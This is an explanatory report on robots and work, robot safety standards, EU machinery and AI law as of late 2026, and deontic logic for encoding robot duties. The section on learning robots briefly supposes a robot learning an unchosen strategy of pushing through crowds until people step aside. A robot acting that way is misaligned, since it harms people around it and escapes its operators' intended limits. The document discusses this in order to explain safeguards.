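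Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied local employment in the United States from 2005 to 2016 and found that robots reduced it at first but later increased it. ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023), a commentary from a technology think tank, takes its headline figure from this study and concludes that robots do not displace labour on balance. The study gives limited support for that conclusion because the reversal came mainly from the car industry. American car production collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so some of those jobs may have returned because people were buying cars again.

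Noahpinion's *American workers need lots and lots of robots* endorses a reply to Acemoglu and Restrepo by Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute. Mishel and Bivens noted that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own data, investment in information technology as a whole was associated with higher employment, and only industrial robots were associated with lower employment. This is a good reason not to blame automation in general for job losses, but people building industrial robots still have reason for concern.

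These numbers all come from industrial robots, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate the effect of a delivery robot. An employer also cannot use an average to decide what it owes the people it lays off, because even if each robot creates 13 jobs somewhere, a porter in his fifties may not get one of them.

### Five arguments for automation

In *The Future Is Rosie?* (2025), the roboticist Riek and the social scientist Irani argue against five claims they often hear from technologists. They call the paper "a motivated literature review" and model it on a technique union organisers use to prepare people to answer common claims, so it does not set out to survey both sides.

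Roboticists often defend automation by saying that nobody wants the jobs it replaces, which they describe as dirty, dangerous and dull. Riek and Irani accept that robots should clear mines and clean up toxic waste, but argue that many other jobs are bad because of low pay, poor equipment or relentless pace, which employers could change. They also cite research in which gravediggers, sanitation workers and oil rig workers usually viewed themselves positively. Pham and colleagues give a good counterexample from car welding, where robots greatly reduced the lung, eye and throat problems that the work used to cause. A porter's job falls somewhere between welding and gravedigging, and Riek and Irani would ask the porters whether they want to keep it.

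*There is a labour shortage.* Riek and Irani argue that the causes of shortages are rarely technological. American teachers leave because of burnout and pay that is low for the cost of living, and public employees leave because understaffing gives them too much work. Robots do not fix these problems. The argument is persuasive for one employer or one sector, but weaker for an ageing country. If hospitals pay porters more, some of the new porters will come from care homes and warehouses, which will then be short of staff. When there are fewer workers for each person who needs care, higher wages cannot fill every post at once, and a robot that carries linen may free somebody to provide care.

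Riek and Irani discuss the claim "We want to augment workers, not replace them." At the bank JP Morgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise, human resources staff and perfumers worked with AI tools meant to assist them. After a year, they had unwittingly trained the tools to do key parts of their jobs. Riek and Irani also describe Hug, a robot for lifting patients at a Japanese nursing home. Residents found it uncomfortable and carers missed the physical contact, so within days it was in a closet. The first two cases are good evidence that assistance can turn into replacement, but Hug is not, because it replaced nobody.

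Riek and Irani dispute the claim that robots will create new and better jobs, citing research that automation has removed more work than it has created for the past 30 years. Many of the new jobs consist of looking after machines. At an automated recycling plant, for example, workers have to step in when wet bags confuse the AI on rainy days. Retraining is also less common than people promise. In a McKinsey survey of more than 300 executives, most called retraining extremely important, but very few had invested in it.

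The best reply to the worry that robots will displace workers is historical. Pham and colleagues note that people have predicted fully automatic production since shortly after the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed power looms in the early nineteenth century. So far, they add, new products and industries have created more tasks than machines took over. Marshall quotes Henry Ford, who wrote that spending on labour-saving machinery always increased employment in his own factories. Ford's experience is weak evidence, since a successful company can grow by taking business and jobs from its competitors. The longer history is stronger evidence, but the weavers still faced lower wages or replacement by cheaper, unskilled workers.

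Riek and Irani expect employers to fill the time automation saves with more work, rather than leave it for leisure, unless workers have the power to prevent it. Similarly, when American households bought washing machines, dishwashers and refrigerators, the time people spent on housework did not fall, because standards of cleanliness rose. Graetz and Michaels' finding that working hours did not change also supports Riek and Irani's view.

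Riek and Irani do not think that automation has to make jobs worse. They cite journalist Simon Head's comparison of a machine workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, with the American manufacturers Caterpillar and John Deere. In Chemnitz, managers send a specification and skilled machinists decide how to make the part, while in the American plants engineers dictate the process in detail and machinists carry it out. According to Head, the American plants have trouble fixing design problems and do not match the German quality. The comparison covers too few workshops to prove that workers' control caused the difference in results, but it shows that people working with similar machines can have very different jobs.

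They therefore advise technologists to slow down, give workers a say in whether and how to introduce robots, and aim for good jobs and good results instead of productivity or profit. They also warn that pleasing the people who test a prototype is not enough, because management will decide how to use the finished product.

One of them met this concern when she took a prototype robot into a busy North American hospital. A nurse's first words to the team were, "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Others called the robot cute and posed for pictures with it, one of them wearing a badge that read "Trust Nurses, Not AI". The slogan comes from National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, which has protested against AI in nursing at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente and elsewhere. The dispute is mainly about software, but it extends to robots. Cathy Kennedy, president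 of the California Nurses Association, said that "no nurse should be replaced by a robot". A union has the best chance of winning this demand if it presses it before the hospital buys anything.

### Why control software comes too late

A hospital decides what happens to its porters' jobs when it signs the contract and sets its staffing budget, before the robot runs. A rule in the robot's software against displacing workers would have almost no effect, because the software checks one delivery at a time and no single delivery puts anyone out of work.

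A programmer could write a rule that leaves a delivery to a porter whenever one is free. The software could easily apply this rule, but the rule would help only if the hospital kept employing porters.

Developers have to deal with displacement before they design the robot. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, include job replacement among the societal issues for groups of cooperating robots. They propose that developers present the idea to stakeholders, who may reject it altogether, before writing any requirements. This would give workers a real chance to stop a robot if they were consulted, but the paper doesn't mention workers or unions among its suggested stakeholders, who include community representatives, lawyers, regulators and the senior managers of the company proposing the system.

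If the project goes ahead, the robot's design still affects how much work people lose and what the remaining work is like. The most obvious design choice is which tasks to give the robot. For example, a delivery robot could carry linen and waste at night and leave porters to transport patients. But Riek and Irani warn that when robots take over the physical part of nursing, managers may come to see the rest, such as talking to patients, as a luxury.

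Developers can also control the pace of work. Pham and colleagues quote a journalist who worked undercover in an Amazon warehouse, where robots brought shelves to the workers. He had nine seconds to deal with each item and a target of 300 items an hour. A rule in the software could help, because the robot's program determines when the next shelf arrives. The robot could wait until the worker calls for the shelf, or keep to a maximum rate that the workers have agreed to. The developers would also need to restrict who can change that setting, to stop a manager from raising the rate later.

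Another choice is how the robot hands work back to people when it gets stuck. Riek and Irani report that staff who take over from failed machines, such as supermarket self-checkouts, often do more work than if they had done the whole job themselves. The nurses in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* feared that a robot arm would make more work for them too. During a trial, developers could record the time staff spend dealing with a stuck robot and subtract it from the time the robot saves.

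Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. Marshall cites the philosopher Coeckelbergh, who worries that dependence on robots makes people's practical know-how obsolete and wants tools that empower people instead. If a robot makes every delivery for five years, a hospital may have nobody left who knows the quickest way to get blood to an operating theatre when the lifts fail. The hospital can prevent this by keeping some porters and having them make some of the deliveries every week.

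## What do the guidelines say about technical risk?

Technical risk is the risk of harm from faults, errors, unforeseen behaviour or security failures in the robot. The cause might be a worn brake, a map that lacks a new step, or an intruder in the control software. Engineers have far more experience with these risks than with risks such as humiliation or job loss, and some of their standards set limits that a laboratory can test.

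### Design first, warnings last

Under BS 8611, designers reduce risk first through design, then safeguards, then warnings, which is the normal order for machines. The general machine safety standard, ISO 12100, sets the same order, and BS 8611 refers designers to that standard for all hazards, including ethical ones, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), legally requires manufacturers to follow this order.

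Suppose the lid of a hospital delivery robot could crush a finger. The designers could fit a lid too light to hurt anyone, a sensor that reverses the lid when it meets resistance, or a warning sticker. The light lid comes first because its safety doesn't depend on a working sensor or on people reading a sticker.

Before choosing, the manufacturer has to estimate how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. The RoboTed table left out severity.

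### Industrial robots

ISO, the international standards body, published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, since an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

Much of the standard concerns *safety functions*, the things a control system does to keep people from harm. The 2011 edition required only a few of them and the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Each has a *performance level*, a grade for how dependably the control system must carry it out, with later letters for greater dependability. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these examples from Part 2:

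| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that a protective device controls cease | d |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second | d |

The emergency stop has the lowest grade because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button, and the Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. A protective stop works automatically, for example when someone breaks a light beam across a doorway, so safety depends more on it.

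The previous edition set level d for all safety-related control functions. Designers can now depart from a default level, but they must justify it with a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only level b. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that Part 1 now includes a test to measure the maximum force such a robot can exert.

For industrial robots that work without a fence and may touch people, Part 2 limits both pressure and force. The pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and the force limits matter most for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. Part 2 also distinguishes trapping a person's hand from pushing their arm aside, because a trapped person cannot move out of the way. An engineer can test whether a robot meets these limits by pressing a sensor against it, but there is no such test for over-trust.

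### Robots that care for people

ISO 10218 does not apply to healthcare, service or consumer robots. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), which covers only robots that stay on the ground and travel no faster than 20 km/h. It excludes toys and medical devices.

A BSI brochure lists the hazards that manufacturers of these robots should assess, including batteries, falls, navigational errors and incorrect autonomous decisions. A robot can make an incorrect decision even when all its parts work, for example by mistaking a glass door for an open doorway. BS 8611 recommends asking why an autonomous system made a decision as well as what it did. The reason matters in this example because replacing the camera would not prevent the error. The brochure also states that ISO 13482 does not cover ethical issues.

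The second edition of ISO's standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. It covers professional and commercial robots as well as personal ones, so it will probably apply to a robot that carries linen round a hospital, although it excludes medical applications.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update covers hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The first two objections are serious, because two manufacturers could follow the same text and build robots that use very different amounts of force to help someone out of bed. The third is less serious, because enforcement is the job of governments.

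### Humanoid robots

ISO is still writing its safety standard for robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. The standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. It covers only workplaces that keep the public out. For humanoids in homes, the draft refers manufacturers to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. If the group keeps to it, the standard will appear in 2028.

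Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers already had more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, over half the world total, according to China's industry ministry. The ministry's draft plan calls for at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on ethics and social impact.

On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. The Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists its requirements. A humanoid would have to remind people throughout its operation that it is a robot, ask the user to confirm before any intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It could not be designed to encourage emotional dependence. These rules address deception and robot addiction, which BS 8611 also lists as hazards,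 but unlike that standard's advice, they would be binding on Chinese manufacturers. The standard is still only a proposal, and public comment on whether to begin the project is open from 3 to 9 December. Eight other mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety, are at the same stage.

Research on humanoid safety is also uneven. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or ethics.

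### Why stopping is not always safe

*Fail-safe design* means designing a robot to reach a safe state when something goes wrong. IEEE (2024) published a standard for this, IEEE 7009-2024, which offers methods and tools for developing fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous systems. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, the chair of the standard's working group, describes it as a framework of requirements that anyone can read for free.

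The robot first has to detect the failure. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was in draft, names three causes: stress from the surroundings, wear, and an inadequate model of the surroundings. Wear is the easiest to detect, because software can compare a joint's commanded position with its actual position. A bad model is harder to detect, since the robot may have no other source of information to check it against. BS 8611 suggests borrowing from aircraft and car makers, who fit duplicate systems and separate safety systems that limit the effects of a failure.

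Next, the robot needs a safe fallback. MyBotShop's *Pertinent Standard*, a robot supplier's account of how the draft would apply in shops, gives three options: stop, take another route or move to a designated safe zone. Stopping suits a four-wheeled robot, but a robot that balances can fall over when it loses power.

If a two-legged robot is carrying a crate through a warehouse and one of its knee motors starts to overheat, cutting the power may make the robot and the crate fall on a nearby worker. If both feet are on the floor, the robot would do better to put the crate down, crouch and then switch off. If it is in the middle of a step, it has no stable position to hold, so it must finish the step first. The failing motor has to keep working during all of this, so the developers have to find out how long the knee will last after the first warning, and set the warning early enough for the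 robot to get down.

The Machinery Regulation allows such a sequence. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. Machines do not need an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. ISO 10218 now also requires a "normal stop" for the end of a shift, which must not make the robot drop its load.

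IEEE has been working on a companion to the fail-safe standard since November 2024. The companion, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, will cover how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally.

### Finding out why the robot did it

After an accident, somebody has to establish what went wrong, and IEEE 7001-2021 is meant to make that possible. Winfield, who chaired the working group, calls a robot transparent if people can find out why it behaves as it does. His account of the draft distinguishes five groups of people, who need different things:

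| Group | What they need |
|---|---|
| Users | Simple explanations of what the robot does and why |
| Safety certifiers | Technical details and verified test results |
| Accident investigators | Logs of what happened before and during the accident |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The certifiers' and investigators' reports, and evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality |
| The wider public | Accessible accounts of how such systems work |

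The working group set out to define levels of transparency for each group that a tester can measure, from a minimum up to the highest achievable. In Winfield's example for users, an old person might ask her care robot, "why did you just do that?", and get an answer in plain language. At a higher level she could ask, "what would you do if I fell down?" This is harder to answer because the software has to work out its own behaviour in a situation that has not arisen. A tester can check the answer by lying down on the floor and comparing what the robot does with what it said it would do.

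A robot can be more transparent to one group than to another. For example, a manufacturer might keep detailed logs for investigators but give the user only a blinking light. Winfield also warns that full transparency may be very hard to achieve in neural networks and in systems that keep learning, which are common in new robots.

Winfield expects investigators to get their logs from something like an aircraft's flight data recorder, which he and Marina Jirotka argued for in 2017 under the name *ethical black box*. If a delivery robot knocks over a patient, investigators should be able to tell from the record whether the robot's scanner missed her or its software detected her and tried to squeeze past. Without the record, the two accidents could look identical, even though the first calls for a new scanner and the second for a new rule.

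The European Union's Machinery Regulation will soon require part of this. Robots with "self-evolving" behaviour will have to be able to record how their safety software reaches its decisions. That data must be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions for five years. But the records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms to the regulation, so the provision does not give an injured patient or her lawyer access to them. Where relevant, the robot must also tell the people who work with it what it is going to do, and why, in a way they can understand.

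### Robots that go on learning

A robot that learns after it is sold may no longer behave like the one the certifiers tested. BS 8611 divides such learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. For example, a delivery robot's environmental learning might include where the nurses leave their trolleys, and its performance enhancement might include how fast it can take a corner without spilling anything. It might also learn a new strategy that nobody chose, such as edging forward in a crowded corridor until people step aside so that it gets through sooner.

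Two robots of the same model can learn different things on different wards and then pose different risks. BS 8611 therefore recommends that designers and operators have a way to identify the changes in each robot. A model number can't identify these changes, so the hospital needs a record of what each robot has learnt and when. If patients on one ward complain of being jostled, the hospital's engineers can then look for a change that might explain it and check whether other robots have changed in the same way.

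Besides record-keeping, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to include in their risk assessment the hazards they can foresee from the way they intend the robot's behaviour to evolve. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and block any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the robot or an operator makes it. People must be able to correct the robot at all times. For example, if the manufacturer identifies close approach as a hazard and sets a minimum distance from people, the robot may learn new routes but may not learn to shrink that distance.

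The duty to foresee does not protect against the most worrying strategies, which are the ones nobody foresaw. The limits on task and space help in some of these cases, because they apply whatever the robot has learnt, but they would not stop a robot from learning to be rude within its permitted space.

The regulation also requires a special assessment procedure before sale, but only for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to carry out safety functions. A robot that learns its routes but relies on a fixed scanner and a fixed stopping rule would be exempt. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions, and most safety engineers would probably want the same.

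### Attackers as a source of injury

A hacker can deliberately cause the same injuries as a fault, and can do so through many robots at once. Winfield and Winkle rated weak security a high risk even for a robot teddy bear. If a robot weighs as much as a person, an attacker could break somebody's leg by raising its speed limit or switching off its scanner.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes cybersecurity requirements, but ANSI notes that they cover cybersecurity only as far as it affects the safety of industrial robots. Copying images from a robot's camera injures nobody, so preventing that theft is a matter for privacy law and an ethical risk assessment.

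Under the Machinery Regulation, control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must be able to show which safety software it has installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. That evidence would help an investigator tell an attack from a faulty update by the hospital's own technician.

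Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard either. A robot that stops when the signal drops may be safe in an empty corridor but hazardous in front of an operating theatre, and an attacker with a jammer could choose where it stops.

### What is law and what is advice

The Machinery Regulation applies in full from 20 January 2027, directly in every EU member state. Until then, the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, remains in force. Shops may keep selling products that lawfully reached the market under the directive. The regulation also covers Northern Ireland, as a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing confirms. It excludes weapons, research machines used temporarily in laboratories, and household appliances covered by EU electrical or radio equipment law, which presumably include robot vacuum cleaners.

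This law defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which is narrower than ethical harm in BS 8611. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress that operators face, and to take into account the principle of avoiding a work rate set by the machine. This principle is directly relevant to warehouse robots that bring a shelf every nine seconds.

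Standards remain voluntary, but some carry legal weight. When the European Commission lists a standard as *harmonised*, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission listed the new ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026 under the old directive, which was to remain in force for about four more months.

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery such as robots, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Act was to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation, with one set of duties for the machine and another for any high-risk AI in it, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended both. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must now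 write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The same date applies to high-risk AI in other regulated products, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers have little detailed guidance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that no harmonised machinery standard covers AI yet, although the regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

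The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for automation or convenience does not qualify. A planner that sets the order in which a delivery robot visits hospital wards may therefore fall outside the definition, even though that order affects how long patients wait for medicine.

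| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Binding in the EU until 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Main requirements binding from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary; harmonised under the old directive |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Voluntary; second edition in final draft in June 2026 |
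| ISO 25785-1, for balancing robots | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| BS 8611, IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 | Voluntary |
| Chinese standard on humanoid ethics | Proposed as mandatory |

### A safe robot that does the wrong thing

Suppose the woman with the care robot falls in her hallway one evening while the robot is on its way to the kitchen. Its scanner detects her, and the protective stop halts it at the correct distance. The next morning, the robot is still waiting for the hallway to clear.

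The robot kept to its speed and force limits, its software has no fault, and its log is complete. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a hazard does not cover this case, because the robot was not the source of her injury. But it could have called for help over its wireless connection. Asimov's First Law at least covers harm through inaction, which limits on speed or force cannot do.

The robot should not improvise either. If calling for help is not part of its defined task, the regulation's limit on self-evolving machines is a reason for it not to start doing so on its own. The limit is sensible, but it means the developers must anticipate the fall. Her question to the robot would have shown that they had not, because a truthful answer would have been that it would stop and wait for her to move.

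Adding the call is easy, but it is difficult to decide when the robot should make it, since she may be on the floor to look for an earring, or may have told the robot never to ring her son. Waiting ten minutes protects her privacy, but she could die if she is bleeding. BS 8611 mentions one option for such decisions, a separate "ethical verification system" that monitors the robot's actions for their ethical outcomes. Developers could run several of these systems side by side, for example one for privacy and one for health, but they would then have to decide what happens when the privacy monitor blocks a call that the health monitor has triggered.

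## How is a rule of conduct written in deontic logic?

Before software can resolve a conflict between a privacy rule and a health rule, someone must write both in a form it can compute with. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, is one such form. According to Shea-Blymyer's *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (2021), philosophers considered its foundations as early as the tenth century, but it did not become a symbolic logic until Georg von Wright's work in 1951.

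The simplest version, *standard deontic logic*, starts from ordinary propositional logic, in which letters stand for statements. Let *c* stand for "the robot calls the son". Then ¬c means that it does not call him, and f → c means that if *f* is true (say, "the woman has fallen"), so is *c*. Standard deontic logic adds the operator O, which means "it ought to be that", so Oc means that it ought to be that the robot calls the son. Permission and prohibition need no operators of their own:

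- *c* is permitted if ¬O¬c, that is, if it is not the case that the robot ought not to call.
- *c* is forbidden if O¬c, that is, if the robot ought not to call.

Logicians explain O using ideal worlds, which are possible worlds where everyone meets every obligation. Oc is true if the robot calls the son in every ideal world.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics* that "ought" cannot be written as "necessarily" in the logics of necessity that engineers already use to verify machines. Whatever is necessarily true is true, so if "ought" worked the same way, everything that ought to happen would happen and nobody could break a rule.

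### The axioms

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give standard deontic logic three axioms and two rules of inference:

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Every tautology | Statements that are true whatever their letters stand for, such as "c or not c", are axioms |
| A2 | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be |
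| A3 | Op → ¬O¬p | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Modus ponens | From p and p → q, infer q | The ordinary rule for "if ... then" |
| Necessitation | If p is proved, infer Op | Whatever logic alone guarantees also ought to be |

Necessitation applies only to statements proved from the axioms, so the fact that a robot ran into a patient does not imply that it ought to have.

A3 causes trouble when two rules conflict, even though it seems obvious. Suppose the health rule yields Oc and the privacy rule yields O¬c. By A3, Oc implies ¬O¬c, which contradicts O¬c. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the software could prove that the robot ought to do anything at all, including drive down the stairs.

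### When someone has already broken a rule

A more surprising contradiction comes from rules that do not seem to clash. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found it in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon called Jones. The first four lines describe his situation, and the rest follow from the axioms.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Os | Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery |
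| 2 | O(s → t) | It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to |
| 3 | ¬s → O¬t | If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will |
| 4 | ¬s | He does not perform it |
| 5 | O(s → t) → (Os → Ot) | A2 |
| 6 | Os → Ot | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | Ot | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O¬t | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | Ot → ¬O¬t | A3 |
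| 10 | ¬O¬t | Modus ponens, lines 7 and 9; contradicts line 8 |

The first four lines describe an ordinary situation. A surgeon can fail to operate, and in that case he should not tell the patient that he will operate.

Writing line 3 in the same style as line 2, as O(¬s → ¬t), removes the contradiction but makes line 3 follow from line 1 alone. If Jones ought to operate, he operates in every ideal world, so any statement that begins "if he does not operate" is trivially true there. The same reasoning also proves the opposite rule, O(¬s → t). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, in many such logics the sentences either contradict each other or are no longer independent.

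Line 3 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only when another obligation has been broken. A robot that works with people needs many of these. For example, a hospital delivery robot ought to bring a patient's medicine by eight. If it is on time, it ought not to alert the nurse, and if it is late, it ought to alert her. If a blocked lift then makes the robot late, it can prove in standard deontic logic both that it ought to alert the nurse and that it ought not to.

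Bringsjord and colleagues considered this a real threat to their method. They wanted robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all obligatory ones, except where actions tie or conflict. A robot that meets both requirements never puts itself in Jones's position, but the people it works with will put it there.

### Rules with exceptions

People have no trouble with Jones because they treat the duty to inform the patient as something that usually holds but lapses when he isn't going to operate. *Defeasible* logics work the same way. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule applies, so a new fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in standard deontic logic. For Jones, the programmer would give the rule "if he does not operate, he ought not to tell" priority over the rule that he ought to tell. When Jones does not operate, the software then concludes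 only that he ought not to tell.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles a similar case, in which a manager ought to review a budget, by requiring derived obligations to be consistent with the known facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists many other proposals from the past half-century, such as tracking how obligations change over time, and finds them too complicated for a puzzle that people solve easily.

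Shea-Blymyer reports the objection that once a rule can lapse, as in defeasible logics, nobody can tell whether an agent broke it or had permission to ignore it. The distinction would matter a great deal to an investigator reading a robot's log after an accident.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a defeasible deontic logic that can avoid this problem. Besides rules and priorities, the logic has chains of duties. One chain in the experiment was "stay out of the centre cell; failing that, leave it". The duty to leave takes effect only when the facts show that the robot has broken the duty to stay out, so the breach remains on record.

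One test of the logic used a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is forbidden. When a sign turns yellow, the arm must bring the cube to a yellow cell for a check. If the cube has not crossed the centre on the way, the sign turns green and an exception with higher priority permits entry to the centre. If the cube has crossed it, the sign turns red. The rules then support both entering the centre and staying out, and a further rule turns this conflict into a duty to stop moving. In standard deontic logic, the same conflict would have let the software prove any statement.

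Like Arkin's ethical governor, a module for military robots, the software checks actions before the robot performs them. It predicts where each push by the arm will leave the cube, and its strictest version discards every push predicted to break a rule. This version kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as a version without the rules. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the version without the rules.

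Most of the violations came from faulty perception. With perfect information about the cube's position, the arm obeyed the law in 93% of runs. Without it, the software concluded 129 times that the cube was in the centre and had to leave, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised compliance substantially, to 88.7%.

In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the rules in the middle of each run, withdrawing any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been permitted to be there until the change. The chain of duties got it out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. This is good evidence that contrary-to-duty rules are useful even when nobody has broken a rule, although the experiment was run only in simulation.

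### Who has to see to it

Another gap in standard deontic logic is that it does not assign obligations to anyone. "It ought to be that the woman on the hallway floor gets help" leaves open whether her robot, her son or a neighbour should help her. The logic also does not distinguish what a machine does from what happens to it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give four statements about a car that an engineer needs to distinguish: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. For example, a car that skids into another lane on a slippery patch changes lanes, but it does not see to it that it changes lanes.

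Logics of agency therefore add an operator for "the agent sees to it that". An agent sees to it that *p* if its action guarantees *p*, whatever anyone or anything else does. A stricter version also requires that *p* could have turned out false, which excludes inevitable events such as the sunrise. The philosopher John Horty combined this operator with obligation, which lets a programmer write "robot R1 ought to see to it that *p*".

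Bringsjord and colleagues used Horty's logic for an example set in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could end the life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. People have rated the four possible outcomes in advance:

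| R1 | R2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives the drug on time | Best |
| Keeps life support on | Delays the drug | Bad |
| Ends life support | Gives the drug on time | Very bad |
| Ends life support | Delays the drug | Worst |

The hospital has four candidate codes of ethics. For each one, the software asks a theorem prover whether the best outcome follows.

| Code | What the robots ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
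|---|---|---|
| Harsh | R1 ought to end life support | No |
| Extended harsh | R1 ought to end life support and R2 ought to delay the drug | No |
| Benevolent | R2 ought not to delay the drug | No |
| Extended benevolent | R2 ought not to delay the drug and R1 ought not to end life support | Yes |

The benevolent code fails because it contains nothing about R1. R1 might well keep the life support on, but nobody can prove that it will. Under the extended code, each robot has an obligation and meets it, and the best outcome follows from the table of ratings. If the prover cannot produce a verdict on an action, the robot has to stop and wait for people to reach one.

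Bringsjord and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the robots meet all their *stringent* obligations. These are roughly the obligations that a robot is obliged to make sure it has, and they treat the obligations in the codes as stringent. The proof therefore does not cover a robot with a jammed drug dispenser, or one that mistakes one patient for the other.

The ratings are also an input to the method. If the administrators had rated "end life support, give the drug" as best because it saves five people, none of the four codes would have passed, but a mixture of the harsh and benevolent codes would have. The method exposed a gap in the benevolent code, and it can show that a code of ethics leads to the outcome people want, but it cannot show that this outcome is right.

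### Deriving obligations from values

In the intensive care example, people write the obligations and rate the outcomes separately. In *Dominance Act Utilitarianism*, another part of Horty's work, obligations come from the ratings. Each possible future gets a number for how good it is. One action dominates another if all its possible futures are at least as good as all those of the other, whatever other agents do, and some are better. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal action guarantees *p*.

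Suppose a delivery robot comes up behind a patient with a walking frame, and someone has given its options these values:

| Action | Value if things go badly | Value if things go well |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind her | 8 | 9 |
| Announce itself and overtake | 5 | 7 |
| Overtake silently | 2 | 4 |

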